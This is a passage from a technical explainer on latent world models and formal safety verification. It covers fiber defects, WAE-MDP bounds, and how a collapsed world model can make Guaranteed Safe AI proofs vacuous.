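If x₂ instead grows at a rate of 0.5x₂ per second, a robot that starts at x₂ = 0 stays safe forever, while one that starts at 0.1 becomes unsafe after about six seconds. The latent state stays at zero in both runs, and the model error is zero. The fiber defect grows without limit, so no certificate based on the latent state exists. Mootz and colleagues prove that, for linear systems under some further conditions, a finite margin is possible exactly when true safety doesn't depend on any hidden, growing direction.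 This condition is weaker than requiring the latent state to keep every unstable mode.

Another experiment used 60 small encoders for a cart with a pole, 30 trained with an extra loss for recovering the cart's position and 30 without it. The average model error was higher with the extra loss, 1.29 compared with 0.96, but the median estimated fiber defect was lower, 0.03 compared with 0.80. With α = 4, the estimated margins left room for a guarantee in 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra loss and in none of those trained without it. With α = 1, they left room for one in only 3 of the encoders trained with the extra loss.

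These are estimates from samples, not proofs, and the encoders received the true physical state instead of images. The cart stayed on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders, so the lack of a guarantee didn't mean that it was unsafe.

### Verifying a policy through a latent model

Formal verification can compute the probability of failure exactly if a model has few enough states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, therefore turn a trained policy and its environment into a small latent model with discrete states, then transfer the results back to the real environment. The average difference in behaviour between the two is at most

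(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

where L_R and L_P are the average reward and transition losses, as in DeepMDP's value bound.

The guarantee assumes that the encoder preserves labels such as "failed" and "not failed", so a loss of safety information shows up in the transition loss. In the earlier example of 950 safe and 50 hazardous transitions, a model with only two latent states, one for each label and at a distance of 1, can do no better than predict that nothing ever fails. Its transition loss is then 0.05. With γ = 0.99 and no reward loss, the bound is 4.95. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound this large correctly shows that the model is useless.

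As with rare rewards, an average loss can hide rare failures. If one transition in 100,000 leads to failure, the same model has a bound of about 0.001. A second bound covers individual states, but it divides by how often the policy visits each one, so it would be about 100 for the state that leads to failure.

Collapse also made an earlier version of the method difficult to train. That version used a variational autoencoder, whose posterior could collapse until every real state mapped to a single latent state. Delgrange and colleagues report that most of the training went into preventing this, using extra regularizers, loss weights that changed gradually, and a special method for selecting stored data. Their new version minimizes the losses in the bound directly and needs none of these measures. It trains up to ten times faster and generally produces more accurate models.

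### What a proof about a collapsed world model would establish

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying this kind of verification to AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. The world model therefore has to predict the effects that the specification covers.

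Suppose the world model's latent state is always c, and the specification forbids latent states that a classifier marks as failures. If the classifier doesn't mark c as a failure, the verifier can prove that the system never fails. This proof is valid, but it applies equally to a controller that drives safely and one that crashes, because the model predicts c for both. If the classifier does mark c as a failure, the verifier can prove that every possible system fails.

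An empty proof can be much harder to recognize when the collapse is selective. A driving model might predict the road and the car accurately but omit pedestrians. A proof that the car stays in its lane could still be informative, but a proof that it never enters a latent state marked as a collision would not rule out hitting a pedestrian. To apply the second proof to real streets, someone would have to show that no latent state the model treats as safe also represents a real collision. The verifier can't establish this from the latent model alone, because that model contains no information about pedestrians.
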